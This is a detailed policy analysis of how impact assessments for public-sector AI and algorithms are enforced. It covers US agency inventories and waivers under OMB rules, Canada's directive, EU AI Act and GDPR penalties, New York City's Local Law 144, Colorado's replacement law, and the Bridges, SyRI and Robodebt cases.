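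The deadline clearly prompted agencies to act. Veterans Affairs had more high-impact uses than any other agency, including tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams, and it completed the form for every one it kept in use. How many systems the order stopped is less clear. Labor and NASA gave no numbers, and a State Department spokesperson said the department had decommissioned nothing, although its inventory showed that it had retired a system. FedScoop describes no case in which OMB itself ordered an agency to switch off a system.

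NASA's remaining high-impact use is the clearest test of the stop order. A spokesperson said the system had the proper guardrails, but NASA's own inventory showed that the independent review was incomplete. The memorandum requires that review as part of the impact assessment, so without a waiver NASA should have stopped using the system until the review was complete. The State Department's position is less clear, because agencies must offer an appeal only "when appropriate".

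The Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency removed the duty to apply safeguards by no longer rating their systems as high-impact. The new ratings may well be correct, since an AI office assistant at a research laboratory and software that organises records are not normally used to make decisions about the public. But the agencies changed the ratings in the same month that the safeguards were due, and an agency that had run out of time could have done the same. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* also reports that several agencies removed high-impact labels around the deadline.

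Few agencies used waivers. FedScoop describes one, for a tool at the Energy Department's Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons from past work. The department's chief AI officer waived the independent review and reported the waiver to OMB, even though the department rates the tool as not high-impact and so did not need a waiver.

Quinn Anex-Ries, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told FedScoop that waivers could become more common as agencies refine their approach. Waivers were probably rare in April because the alternatives were easier. An agency that grants a waiver must write a justification, tell OMB, publish a summary and renew the decision every year. An agency that directly reclassifies a use as not high-impact may not have to publish an explanation.

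### Two versions of the Veterans Affairs inventory

Other figures from April make Veterans Affairs look much worse. Das and colleagues found that the department had left the question about potential impacts blank for 94 deployed high-impact uses in OMB's consolidated inventory, whereas FedScoop reported that the department had completed the fields for 90.

The two figures probably come from different files. The department kept 90 high-impact uses in deployment and moved four out. Together these make 94, the number of blanks in the consolidated inventory. OMB published that inventory on 14 April, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026), but it seems to contain the department's entries from before its update. Das and colleagues note that Veterans Affairs later completed most of its answers, and that readers of OMB's file cannot tell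 an unanswered question from a pending update.

The old file also inflates a widely quoted figure. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about safeguards. The consolidated file has about 227 such uses, so if Brookings counted the same ones, at least 193 had gaps. Even if all 94 uses from Veterans Affairs were among them, at least 99 of the other 133, or about three in four, also had gaps.

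An agency can also fill in a field without having done the work it covers, and an official who counted only blank fields would miss this. Das and colleagues found that only 18.1% of the deployed high-impact uses had established training for the people who operate them. Every Justice Department entry described the training as in progress. Homeland Security was already using a tool to screen résumés when it wrote that it would identify the tool's potential impacts during the impact assessment.

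### Homeland Security's update in July

Homeland Security, which has more than 50 high-impact uses at various stages, published its update in July 2026, over three months late. The department had been through a long partial shutdown that spring, but OMB had announced the deadline a year in advance. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that the department had filled in most of the missing safeguards. The update does not show whether the safeguards existed before July and the department had only failed to publish them, or whether they did not exist and it should have stopped using the systems in April.

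Some of the changes also reduced what the public could see. The department's Customs and Border Protection agency lowered the rating of its "Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity" tool and deleted the safeguard information it had published, without giving a reason. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a tool that captures and analyses licence plates back to the pilot stage, though the tool had been operational since September 2025. ICE also deleted the tool's safeguard fields, all of which had read "in-progress". A pilot has to be limited in scale and duration, and ICE did not explain how a tool already in operation met that condition.

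Another entry showed that the earlier inventory was wrong. In January, ICE listed a high-impact translation tool used in immigration interviews as not yet deployed, but in July it gave the tool's start date as June 2025. Because the form asks about safeguards only for deployed uses, ICE had interviewed people through the tool for about a year without having to report its safeguards.

The department also retired four uses, including the résumé screener and Hurricane Score, which ICE had used since 2019 to rate people from one to five on how likely they were to abscond while their immigration cases were pending. In 2024, ICE described an established process for challenging a score, but in the version of the 2025 inventory that Das and colleagues studied, it answered that the law precluded an appeal. Retiring the tool removed that problem for future cases. FedScoop reports no official reason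 for the decision, so the retirement is not evidence that the deadline forced ICE to act.

The update also contained some better disclosures. The Transportation Security Administration reclassified a screening tool called Answer Engine as high-impact and described its safeguards, but marked the appeal process as not applicable. Tom Bowman, a lawyer at the Center for Democracy & Technology, praised the reclassification but pointed out that the tool could lead to someone being detained or prevented from travelling. If so, an appeal process seems appropriate.

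Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argue in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS and ICE failed to meet even the administration's minimal transparency standards. That criticism seems fair for the deleted fields and the missed deadline, but less fair for the entries DHS corrected.

### A waiver for any rule

A new internal directive on AI took effect at the Department of Homeland Security in September 2026. It keeps the department's ban on using AI for improper large-scale monitoring or tracking of people, but lets the chief AI officer waive any requirement in the directive, including its bans, as FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026) reports.

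Bowman told FedScoop that a rule is not a rule if it includes a way to turn it off. He objected that the officer can grant a waiver with no expiry date, without independent review from the privacy or civil rights offices and without having to notify Congress or the public.

The power has one limit, which is that a waiver must be consistent with law, regulation and government-wide policy. OMB's conditions, including the annual renewal and the published summary, should therefore still apply if the officer waives one of the seven practices. Homeland Security's self-imposed restrictions are at greater risk, because OMB's memorandum sets no conditions for lifting them. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, doubted that the consistency requirement would matter much in practice, because a capable officer could write a justification explaining away any conflict.

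### Approval and sanctions in Canada

In Canada, riskier systems need more senior approval, from the deputy head at Level III and the Treasury Board at Level IV. OMB, by contrast, tells agency heads to let trained officials accept risk "at the lowest appropriate level". It prefers officials who are accountable for the programme's results, who know the work well but also need it to succeed.

In Canada, a central board also decides on exceptions, whereas a US agency's own officer can grant a waiver. But the US rules are more open about waivers, because agencies must publish a summary of each one.

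Unlike OMB's memorandum, the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's directive provides for sanctions. If a department breaks the rules, the Treasury Board can take any measure allowed by the Financial Administration Act that it considers appropriate. The directive refers to a general compliance framework for government policies, in which the possible consequences range from closer supervision to limits on spending for institutions, and from extra training to dismissal for individuals.

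There is no well-known case of the Treasury Board using any of these sanctions over a missing or inaccurate algorithmic impact assessment. A quiet warning or a disciplinary measure would not normally become public, so someone may still have faced consequences. The heavier sanctions are also awkward to use. If the Treasury Board restricted the benefits agency's spending because of an unassessed model, claimants might wait even longer for their payments. A narrower measure, such as freezing only the model's budget, would be easier to use and therefore a more believable threat.

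### Why an applicant cannot enforce a directive

A policy directive is an instruction from one part of the executive to another. If the benefits agency never assesses its model, it has disobeyed the Treasury Board or OMB, which can act on the breach or overlook it. The applicant whose payment is late was not a party to the instruction. OMB's memorandum states in a footnote that it "does not create rights or obligations for the public".

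Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires departments to tell clients about "any applicable recourse options", meaning options that already exist in other law. A refused applicant can use those to challenge the refusal, but the directive does not add a right to challenge the lack of an algorithmic impact assessment.

Canada's 1983 Privacy Act adds little enforcement. The Privacy Commissioner can investigate how a department used someone's information but can only recommend a remedy. The Act lets people go to the Federal Court if a department refuses them access to their own information, but not if it misuses that information. The duty to carry out a privacy impact assessment comes from Treasury Board policy rather than the Act.

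How much the 2026 proposals to reform the Act would help applicants therefore depends on whether Parliament would turn such policy duties into law and whether it would give anyone the power to enforce them. If the Act required a privacy assessment and let the commissioner order a department to stop using personal data until it had completed one, a family flagged by the benefits model could make a complaint that led to a binding order. If Parliament created only the duty, the commissioner could report a clearer breach but still could not end it.

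Reform would also have to mention algorithmic impact assessments to cover them directly. Otherwise, the family might be able to challenge the agency for using out-of-date income records, but not for scoring the assessment questionnaire too low.

### Officials who enforce the rules and promote AI

Internal enforcement is quick. US agencies had a year from OMB's memorandum to put safeguards in place, while the EU's rules for comparable systems will apply more than three years after the AI Act became law. Officials inside an agency also know how staff use a model, and can read its test results without a court order or a public records request. If its error rate rises for a group such as lone parents, they can switch it off the same day without proving that it broke the law.

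The main weakness is that OMB tells chief AI officers to promote the use of AI as well as to oversee compliance and decide on waivers. These duties conflict when an officer has to stop a popular tool. The White House's *Eliminating Barriers for Federal Artificial Intelligence Use and Procurement*, a fact sheet published with the memorandum, describes the officers as "change agents and AI advocates".

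Central offices have the same conflict. In August 2026, the federal personnel office issued advice that generally keeps common hiring tools out of the high-impact category. Its chief information officer wrote that the advice was meant to help "overly cautious" agencies, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). Anex-Ries welcomed the clearer instructions but worried that a tool could summarise and recommend candidates without any of the seven safeguards. The personnel office also reminded agencies that a high-impact rating does not prohibit a tool, so they have good reason to apply the rating when in doubt.

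The two roles do not always conflict. An officer who wants staff to trust AI has a reason to remove tools that fail, and an officer who can only block projects may hear about them too late. But when one officer holds both roles, nobody in the agency has the job of questioning a convenient waiver or downgrade. Requiring the privacy or civil rights office to agree to any waiver or downgrade would be a simple improvement.

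Staff shortages also limit internal enforcement. The Federation of American Scientists warns that agencies now have to build much of their own compliance systems, so people served by poorly funded agencies may get weaker protection. In October 2026, an IT official at the Department of Agriculture said cuts had made keeping a human in the loop "untenable" (Will 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). If the benefits agency lost half its investigators, it could still document human oversight of every flag, but each file would get less attention.

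Inspectors general, who audit US agencies from within, avoid part of this conflict because they have no duty to promote AI. The inspector general's office at the Department of Veterans Affairs examined how staff used two general-purpose chat tools in clinical care and identified a risk to patient safety. It could look at the department's practice directly instead of relying on its inventory. But inspectors general can only recommend changes, so the department still decides whether to restrict the tools.

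## Enforcement by regulators

Unlike an inspector general, a regulator with statutory powers can sometimes make an agency switch a system off. It can read files and issue orders without the agency's consent, and in some countries it can also impose fines. In the EU, the national market surveillance authorities that receive fundamental rights impact assessments (FRIAs) will handle most of this enforcement for high-risk AI from December 2027.

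### No stated fine for a missing FRIA

Suppose the benefits agency launches its model in January 2028 without a fundamental rights impact assessment. It would breach Article 27 of the AI Act, but the Act sets no fine for that breach. Article 99(4), reproduced as amended in July 2026 in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, lists the provisions whose breach can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or, for companies, 3% of worldwide turnover if that is higher. The list includes a deployer's duties under Article 26, such as assigning human oversight to competent staff, but not Article 27. Legislators added an item to the list in 2026 but did not add Article 27. The agency could therefore face an EU-level fine for assigning untrained investigators to oversee the model, but not for failing to consider whom the model might harm.

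National parliaments can fill the gap, because Article 99(1) requires every member state to set effective, proportionate and dissuasive penalties for "any infringement" of the Act. But they may be warnings or other non-monetary measures, so the penalty for skipping a FRIA will vary from country to country.

Public bodies may be exempt from fines altogether. Under Article 99(8) of the Act, each member state decides "to what extent" regulators can fine them. The natural reading is that a state can rule out fines entirely, though the Act does not state this explicitly. Germany and Austria already exempt most public bodies from data protection fines.

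A poor FRIA is harder to punish than a missing one. Article 99(5) allows fines of up to €7.5 million for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, but only when an organisation supplies it "in reply to a request". The agency sends its FRIA without being asked. If it left out the finding that the model wrongly flags 14% of recent immigrants, it probably could not be fined under Article 99(5) unless the authority asked about error rates and got a misleading answer. An authority that doubts a FRIA should therefore put its questions in writing.

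The 2026 amendments gave the European Commission's AI Office stronger powers than the Act gives national authorities. The European Parliament and Council let it fine breaches of any applicable provision, "including those not listed in Article 99(4)", and impose daily penalties until an organisation complies. But the AI Office mainly supervises systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model, and it covers deployers only if they are also the provider or belong to the provider's corporate group. If the benefits agency used a large AI company's chatbot to judge eligibility, the AI Office would supervise the vendor and the national authority would supervise the agency. The national authority could ask the AI Office to examine the vendor, and the Office would have up to four months to say whether it would act.

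### Orders to correct or stop a system

Since the market surveillance authority does not have to approve the FRIA, its strongest powers apply after launch. Under Article 79, it must evaluate a system if it has sufficient reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. If it finds a breach, it must order the organisation responsible to correct or withdraw the system within 15 working days at most. If the organisation does not comply, the authority can prohibit or restrict the system. Under Article 82, it can also require changes to a system that complies with the Act but still puts people's rights at risk.

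These powers come from product safety law, which governments wrote to get faulty goods off the market, so they fit a public body's own software less well. The agency's lawyers could argue that a missing document is not in itself a risk to anyone, so Article 79 does not apply. The authority would have a much stronger case if it could show that recent immigrants were six times as likely as other applicants to be wrongly flagged. It would need the agency's test results to show this, and an agency that never wrote a FRIA may not have any.

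A government can also be stricter with its own agencies. Gill-Pedro, a legal scholar at Lund University, argues that EU law does not cover a public authority's decision not to use AI, or to conduct a deeper assessment than Article 27 requires. On his reading, a vendor that lost business because of such a decision could not challenge it under the EU's internal market rules or its fundamental rights provisions. If he is right, a member state could tell its agencies to wait for the regulator's comments before they launch anything, with little risk that vendors would sue.

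### Rights bodies and complainants

An equality body or data protection authority may understand discrimination better than an authority that works mostly on product rules. Article 77 gives such bodies access to documents that organisations keep under the Act, if they need them for their own work. Under the 2024 version, they could request documents directly and then inform the market surveillance authority. Under the 2026 version, they ask that authority, which must provide access without undue delay and, where necessary, obtain the documents from the provider or deployer.

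This gives the benefits agency one regulator to deal with instead of several, but an equality body's investigation can move only as fast as another office answers its requests. If the documents are not enough to establish whether the model discriminates, the equality body can ask the authority to organise a technical test. Article 77 does not let it order the agency to stop. It would need powers under national equality law to do that, and many equality bodies can only issue opinions or support a court case.

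Under Article 85, any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to the market surveillance authority. The authority must take the complaint "into account" when it plans its work, but it does not have to investigate each complaint or report back. EU data protection law gives complainants stronger rights. A regulator must investigate their complaints to the extent appropriate, and a complainant who hears nothing for three months can go to court.

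Complainants also need grounds for a complaint. Article 86 will help, because people can ask a deployer to explain the AI system's role in a decision that significantly affects them. But it applies only to decisions that the deployer bases on the system's output, and the agency might argue that its investigator made the decision independently.

### The national authorities

Member states had until August 2025 to name their authorities, and many missed the deadline, which contributed to the postponement of the high-risk rules.

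Countries that named authorities chose different models. Spain set up an AI supervision agency in 2023. Denmark's parliament divided the work in May 2025 between the Agency for Digital Government, the data protection regulator and the courts administration. Italy's AI law of September 2025 put the National Cybersecurity Agency, which answers to the prime minister's office, in charge of inspections and sanctions. Ireland named 15 authorities the same month, so an applicant there may first have to work out which one to write to.

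The Act requires authorities to act independently and governments to give them enough money and staff, but it sets no minimum budget or staffing level. Independence matters more here than in ordinary product regulation because the body under investigation may be a ministry in the same government. A digital agency that helps departments adopt AI and also enforces the rules against them would have the same conflict of interest as a chief AI officer in Washington.

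### What data protection regulators already do

A benefits agency that skips its data protection impact assessment (DPIA) can already face sanctions. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation allows fines of up to €10 million, or 2% of a company's turnover, for breaching the duty to carry one out. Regulators can also ban the processing, temporarily or permanently. As with the AI Act, member states can exempt public bodies from fines. Britain's regulator can fine them but has generally preferred public reprimands since 2022.

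Regulators in Sweden, the Netherlands and Denmark have each acted against a public body over a missing or mishandled assessment.

| Public body | What it did | Fault in the assessment | Sanction | Did the system stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary education board in Skellefteå, Sweden (2019) | Used facial recognition for three weeks to record the attendance of 22 pupils | The risk assessment fell short of a DPIA, and the board did not consult the regulator | SEK 200,000 (about €20,000) and a warning | The trial was already over, but the board had considered resuming it |
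| Dutch tax administration (2022) | Kept a list of about 270,000 people linked to possible fraud | It waited more than a year to ask its data protection officer about the DPIA | €3.7 million, including €450,000 for that delay | The administration had switched the list off in February 2020 |
| Helsingør municipality, Denmark (2022) | Used Google laptops and software in its schools | It had not properly assessed the risks to pupils | A ban on using the software, with no fine | Yes, but the regulator suspended the ban after about eight weeks |

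The Swedish and Dutch regulators punished several breaches at once, including processing without a valid legal basis. A late or inadequate DPIA is usually one charge among many, and rarely the most serious. The Dutch decision is unusual in setting a separate fine for the DPIA breach.

Only the Danish regulator stopped a system that was still in use. Its order had an immediate effect, and the municipality had to produce the missing analysis before it could count on getting the laptops back. But schools had built their lessons around the software, and the regulator soon gave the municipality more time. A benefits agency could similarly argue that it depends on its system if it had dismissed the staff who used to select files by hand. Regulators therefore have the most influence before an agency depends on a system, but they are also least likely to know about the system at that stage.

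The Dutch fine came more than two years after the list was withdrawn. It could still deter other agencies, but it moved money from one part of the state to another and did not by itself help the people on the list.

### Local Law 144 in New York City

There is not yet evidence from the EU of how regulators will enforce a dedicated AI review duty, but researchers and state auditors have both measured compliance with New York City's Local Law 144. That law applies to hiring and promotion, and mostly to private employers, but it raises the same problem as the rules for public bodies, because organisations decide for themselves whether their systems are covered.

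New York City has enforced its law on automated employment decision tools since July 2023. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), employers may not use such a tool unless it has had a bias audit and they have given the required notices. An independent auditor must check the tool every year for differences by sex, race and ethnicity, and the employer must post a summary online. The employer may then use the tool whatever the audit finds, though discrimination law still applies.

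*Null Compliance* (2024) describes the first large compliance check. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for a job, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers then verified the findings and wrote to employers to ask what the search had missed. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of these, 14 reports and 12 notices came from the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time.

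The researchers explain that nobody can say how many of the roughly 95% of employers without a posted audit broke the law. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human discretion, for instance because the employer gives its score more weight than any other factor. Two companies could therefore buy identical software but have different duties because they weigh its scores differently. An employer with no audit on its website might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or might be hiding a bad result. The public cannot tell these cases apart. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that the public can count the employers who comply but not those who don't.

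Of the 26 employers that replied, 23 used this discretion to say that the law did not apply to them. One company that used automated tools had stopped using them for jobs in New York. Another published an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that the law did not cover its tool.

Employers with poor results also had a reason not to publish their audits. US discrimination investigators often look more closely if one group's selection rate is below four-fifths of another's. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits fell below that threshold. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market would fall below it, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post the results. The fine for not publishing is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year by the researchers' calculation, while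 a discrimination case could cost far more. The published audits therefore probably show better results than audits overall, although the researchers could not prove this.

Evidence of compliance was still scarce a year later. Gerchick (2025) collected every public audit available by early November 2024 and found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. This figure has the same limitation, since some of those companies may not use covered tools in New York.

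### The Comptroller's audit and the city's reply

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection could have investigated the lack of disclosure. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller judged the enforcement system "ineffective".

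The department had relied mainly on complaints but received very few. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a post on a technology vendor's blog, reports two in two years. Of the test calls auditors made to the city's information line, 75% never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that one caller was told to complain to the employer suspected of breaking the law.

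The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as the auditor's independence, the data and how employers posted the results. The department had a formal enforcement workbook and could have asked the city's technology office for help, but it had used neither when deciding whether companies complied.

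The department's choice of companies was as serious a weakness as the quality of the checks. All 32 came from lists of published audits compiled at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, so the department examined employers that had at least tried to comply and did not examine those that had published nothing.

*Null Compliance* had blamed the law, which the researchers read as giving the department no power to investigate without a complaint. The Comptroller concluded that the law allows the department to enforce it proactively, but that the department rarely did so. The department's defence supports the Comptroller's reading, because it cited a lack of resources rather than a lack of authority.

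The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complainants, better tracking, technical advice from the city's experts, and interviews and demonstrations of tools. But it declined to research why so few people complained, to set up a process for finding unreported breaches, or to investigate all of the 17 potential violations the auditors had identified. It also said it had seen no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but this is a weak defence because it had hardly looked for any.

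Enforcement may now improve for reasons that have little to do with the audit. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money and staff, a new research and analytics division, and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. Its early priorities include algorithmic decisions, pricing and subscriptions. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how these tools affect employees. Neither change gives the department a list of the employers that use the tools.

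### Colorado drops the assessment

Colorado passed a broader law in 2024. It would have required organisations that used AI in important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing, to complete an annual impact assessment, which the state's attorney general could have demanded to see. Legislators postponed the law, and the state repealed and replaced it on 14 May 2026 before it took effect, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026).

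The replacement, the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 and does not require impact assessments. It relies on telling people about automated decisions, explaining unfavourable ones and offering human review. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift in focus from the technology to its real-world outcomes. The change offers more to someone who has already been refused a loan, but it removes the one document in which an organisation would have had to look for a pattern across all its refusals. A regulator will find it harder to piece that pattern together from individual complaints.

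As of December 2026, the details are unsettled. The attorney general issued draft rules on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. He kept the January date but said he would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while organisations adjust. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, that this promise is undefined and would not bind later decisions. The Chamber wants at least 12 months between the final rules and the first obligations, or another form of grace period. Its complaint about vagueness is fair, and the public has the same problem, since nobody can tell which violations the state will overlook.

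The courts may also intervene. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that enforcement has been suspended since the AI company xAI sued in April. That suit challenged the old law, so its effect on the new one is uncertain.

### Finding an agency that stays silent

To catch the benefits agency in 2028, a regulator would first need to know that the model existed. New York City never required employers to submit their audits to a central repository. Its record of its own algorithms is not much more reliable, because it relies on agencies to report them. State auditors criticised this practice in 2026, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

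The EU has a better starting point because public bodies will have to register their use of most high-risk systems in the EU database and include a summary of the FRIA in each entry. An official could compare the entries with the assessments received and write to every body that had registered a system but sent no assessment. This would take a few days and require no technical skill. It would miss agencies that had not registered and systems that vendors had wrongly classified as exempt, so the authority should also check public contracts for software that scores or ranks people.

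The authority would then need the agency's error rates, a sample of its flags, and someone who can interpret them. New York's experience suggests that borrowing experts from another office works only if staff are required to consult them. A small authority could require a technical opinion on every system that affects benefits, policing or migration, and check the rest only for missing items.

Like Canada's spending limits, a fine could hurt the agency's claimants. An order to stop using the flags until the agency completes its FRIA would work better, because it would give the managers who wanted the model a reason to finish the assessment quickly. The order should also set a standard for the assessment, such as requiring error rates for each affected group. Otherwise, the agency could restart the model after hastily writing six paragraphs.

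## Enforcement through the courts

A regulator can open an investigation itself, but a court has to wait for someone to sue. Once someone does, judges can often go further than regulators. Courts can cancel a decision about one family, order payments to thousands of people, or strike down the law that allowed a system.

### What a claimant must show

A claimant needs standing, which means a close enough connection to the dispute, and must prove that the public body breached a legally binding duty. An applicant whose payment the hypothetical benefits agency delayed would easily have standing, but she may not know that a model flagged her. A claimants' association may know more about the model, but some courts would refuse to hear it unless the model had affected one of its members. Claimants cannot sue directly under Canada's directive or OMB's memorandum, because both are instructions within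 government. In the EU and Britain, by contrast, the duty to write a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) is in legislation.

If a claimant wins, the court can grant several remedies. A declaration states that the agency broke the law and leaves the agency to decide how to respond. Annulment cancels a decision, so the agency has to make it again and may reach the same result. An injunction can order the agency to stop using the model. To get damages, the claimant normally has to prove that the breach caused her harm, which is hard if the breach is a missing document. In many countries, judges can also refuse a remedy after finding a breach.

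As of December 2026, no well-known judgment has depended on an impact assessment written specifically for AI. The closest precedent concerns a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) for facial recognition in Wales.

### Facial recognition in Cardiff

South Wales Police used cameras that scanned the faces of passers-by and compared them with a watchlist. Edward Bridges, a Cardiff resident, challenged the force's use of the system in a shopping street in December 2017 and at an arena in March 2018. He lost in the lower court, but the Court of Appeal upheld three of his five grounds in *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020).

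The force had written a DPIA, and the judges thought some criticisms of it were unfair. The DPIA explained how the system worked, acknowledged that the police wanted to scan as many people as possible, and discussed the right to privacy. But it concluded that the scanning would be lawful. The judges disagreed, because the rules gave officers too much freedom to decide whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras. The DPIA had therefore failed to assess the risks created by that freedom, or any measures to address them.

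This makes *Bridges* a weaker precedent against poor assessments than it first appears. The judges faulted the DPIA because they had found a fault in the legal rules, and did not assess the document against a general standard of quality. If the benefits agency had a sound legal basis and wrote a thorough DPIA that underestimated the harm of late payments, a claimant could not rely on this part of the ruling.

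The ruling on equality is more useful to claimants. Public authorities in Britain must have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. This duty is procedural, so Bridges did not have to prove that the software was biased. He argued that the police had never tried to find out whether it was. The vendor would not release details of its training data because it considered them commercially sensitive.

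The police relied partly on an officer's review of 290 alerts, 208 of them false. Of the alerts for women, 82% were false, compared with 66% for men. The officer attributed many of the women's false alerts to two watchlist faces with very common features, and concluded that he had seen no bias. The judges rejected this evidence because it covered only people who had triggered an alert. The police deleted everyone else's data almost immediately, so nobody knew how many women or members of ethnic minorities had walked past the cameras, or what share of each group had been wrongly flagged.

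The police also pointed out that a person checked every match before anyone acted on it. The judges replied that people make mistakes in identifying faces too, and that a human check did not excuse the force from finding out about the software. They said it made no difference that the police were only running a pilot, since a pilot is a good time to gather such information. The Court of Appeal said the lower court had "put the cart before the horse" by stressing that there was no evidence of bias in this particular software.

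Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020), in *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, describe the underlying question as whether the government or the person affected should bear the burden of testing a government algorithm. In *Bridges*, the police had to take reasonable steps to test the algorithm they used, and could not leave this to the vendor. If the benefits agency were in Britain and had bought its model without obtaining error rates by sex or race, a claimant could cite *Bridges* to argue that the agency had not taken reasonable steps to test it.

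The Court of Appeal declared only that the police had acted unlawfully. It did not ban the system or award damages, and the parties had agreed to pay their own costs. South Wales Police still uses live facial recognition. It and London's Metropolitan Police later commissioned tests from the National Physical Laboratory, which reported in 2023 that the software showed no statistically significant difference between groups at the setting the police used. At lower settings, it wrongly matched more Black people. The tests gave the police some of the evidence that Bridges said was missing.

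### The Dutch law behind SyRI

A claimant can also challenge the legislation that permits a system. The Dutch government used SyRI, short for "system risk indication", to combine data from different public bodies to detect possible fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. Five organisations and two individuals sued the state. Dutch law lets organisations sue in the public interest, so the case could proceed without finding a family that SyRI had wrongly flagged.

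In 2020, the Hague District Court held that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*). The court accepted that detecting fraud was a "pressing social need" (OpenGlobalRights, *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states*). But it found that the law did not strike a fair balance between that aim and people's privacy, and it gave heavy weight to SyRI's lack of transparency. It declared the legislation non-binding (Dommering, 2020, *Annotatie NJ 2020/386*).

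The government did not appeal and stopped using SyRI. This was a much bigger victory than *Bridges*, because a better assessment could not have rescued a system that no longer had a legal basis. But the ruling covered only the SyRI legislation. It did not stop Amsterdam from piloting Smart Check in 2023, and in 2024 the Dutch parliament passed a new law on data sharing between public bodies, which critics had nicknamed "Super SyRI". When a court strikes down a system's legal basis, legislators can write a new one with more safeguards.

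### Debts with no legal basis in Australia

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 to 2019 and used simple arithmetic. The government took each benefit recipient's annual income from tax office records, divided it evenly across the fortnights, and compared the result with the income the recipient had to declare every fortnight.

Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost the job and claimed benefits in the second half. Averaging that income over the year would give them A$1,000 every fortnight, including the 13 in which they earned nothing, so they would seem to have hidden A$13,000. Unless they could explain the discrepancy, often with payslips from years earlier, the government would demand repayment.

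The government wrongly claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people by averaging their annual income, and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). An impact assessment might have exposed the problem but could not have made the debts lawful, because social security law based each payment on what a person earned in that fortnight, which an annual average could not show.

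Victoria Legal Aid's *An in-depth look at our robo-debt test case* (2020) describes how hard it was to get a court to rule on the scheme. The first client, Madeleine Masterton, sued in February 2019 over a debt of A$3,725. Within a week the government cut the debt to A$603, and it later cancelled the rest. It then argued that the court had nothing left to decide.

The lawyers therefore filed a second case, for Deanna Amato. The averaging had overstated her income almost fourfold for the relevant weeks. The government had taken her tax refund of more than A$1,700 towards a debt of A$3,215. After she sued, it obtained her payslips and found she had been overpaid by A$1.48. About two weeks before the hearing, the government told staff to stop raising debts based only on averages. A week later it agreed to court orders that declared her debt invalid.

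The lawsuit helped end the main practice before any judge had ruled on it, though other pressure was also growing, including a Senate inquiry and plans for a class action.

The government did not settle the class action until 2021, when it agreed to pay A$112 million on top of refunds. The judge thought that people who had repaid unlawful debts had a strong claim for unjust enrichment, meaning that the government had kept money it had no right to. He considered the negligence claims weak because he doubted that the government owed a duty of care. People from whom the government had recovered nothing received no money, however much the demands had distressed them.

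He also saw little evidence that officials had known the scheme was unlawful. More evidence emerged in the 2023 report of a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong powers to obtain documents. It found that government lawyers had warned in late 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law. In February 2015 officials passed advice to the two responsible ministers that the scheme would need a change in legislation. But the proposal that later went through Cabinet mentioned no legal risk and said no new legislation was needed.

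These documents supported a new claim for misfeasance in public office. A claimant has to prove that an official knew an act was unlawful, or was recklessly indifferent to whether it was, and knew of or recklessly ignored the likely harm. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the judge approved a further A$475 million in compensation, more than four times the first settlement. Because the parties settled, he did not have to decide whether any official had committed misfeasance.

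Most people who repaid unlawful debts can choose a fixed payment of A$1,750 or ask for an individual assessment of their losses. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* gives mid-2028 as the expected date for the first individually assessed payments, about 13 years after the scheme began.

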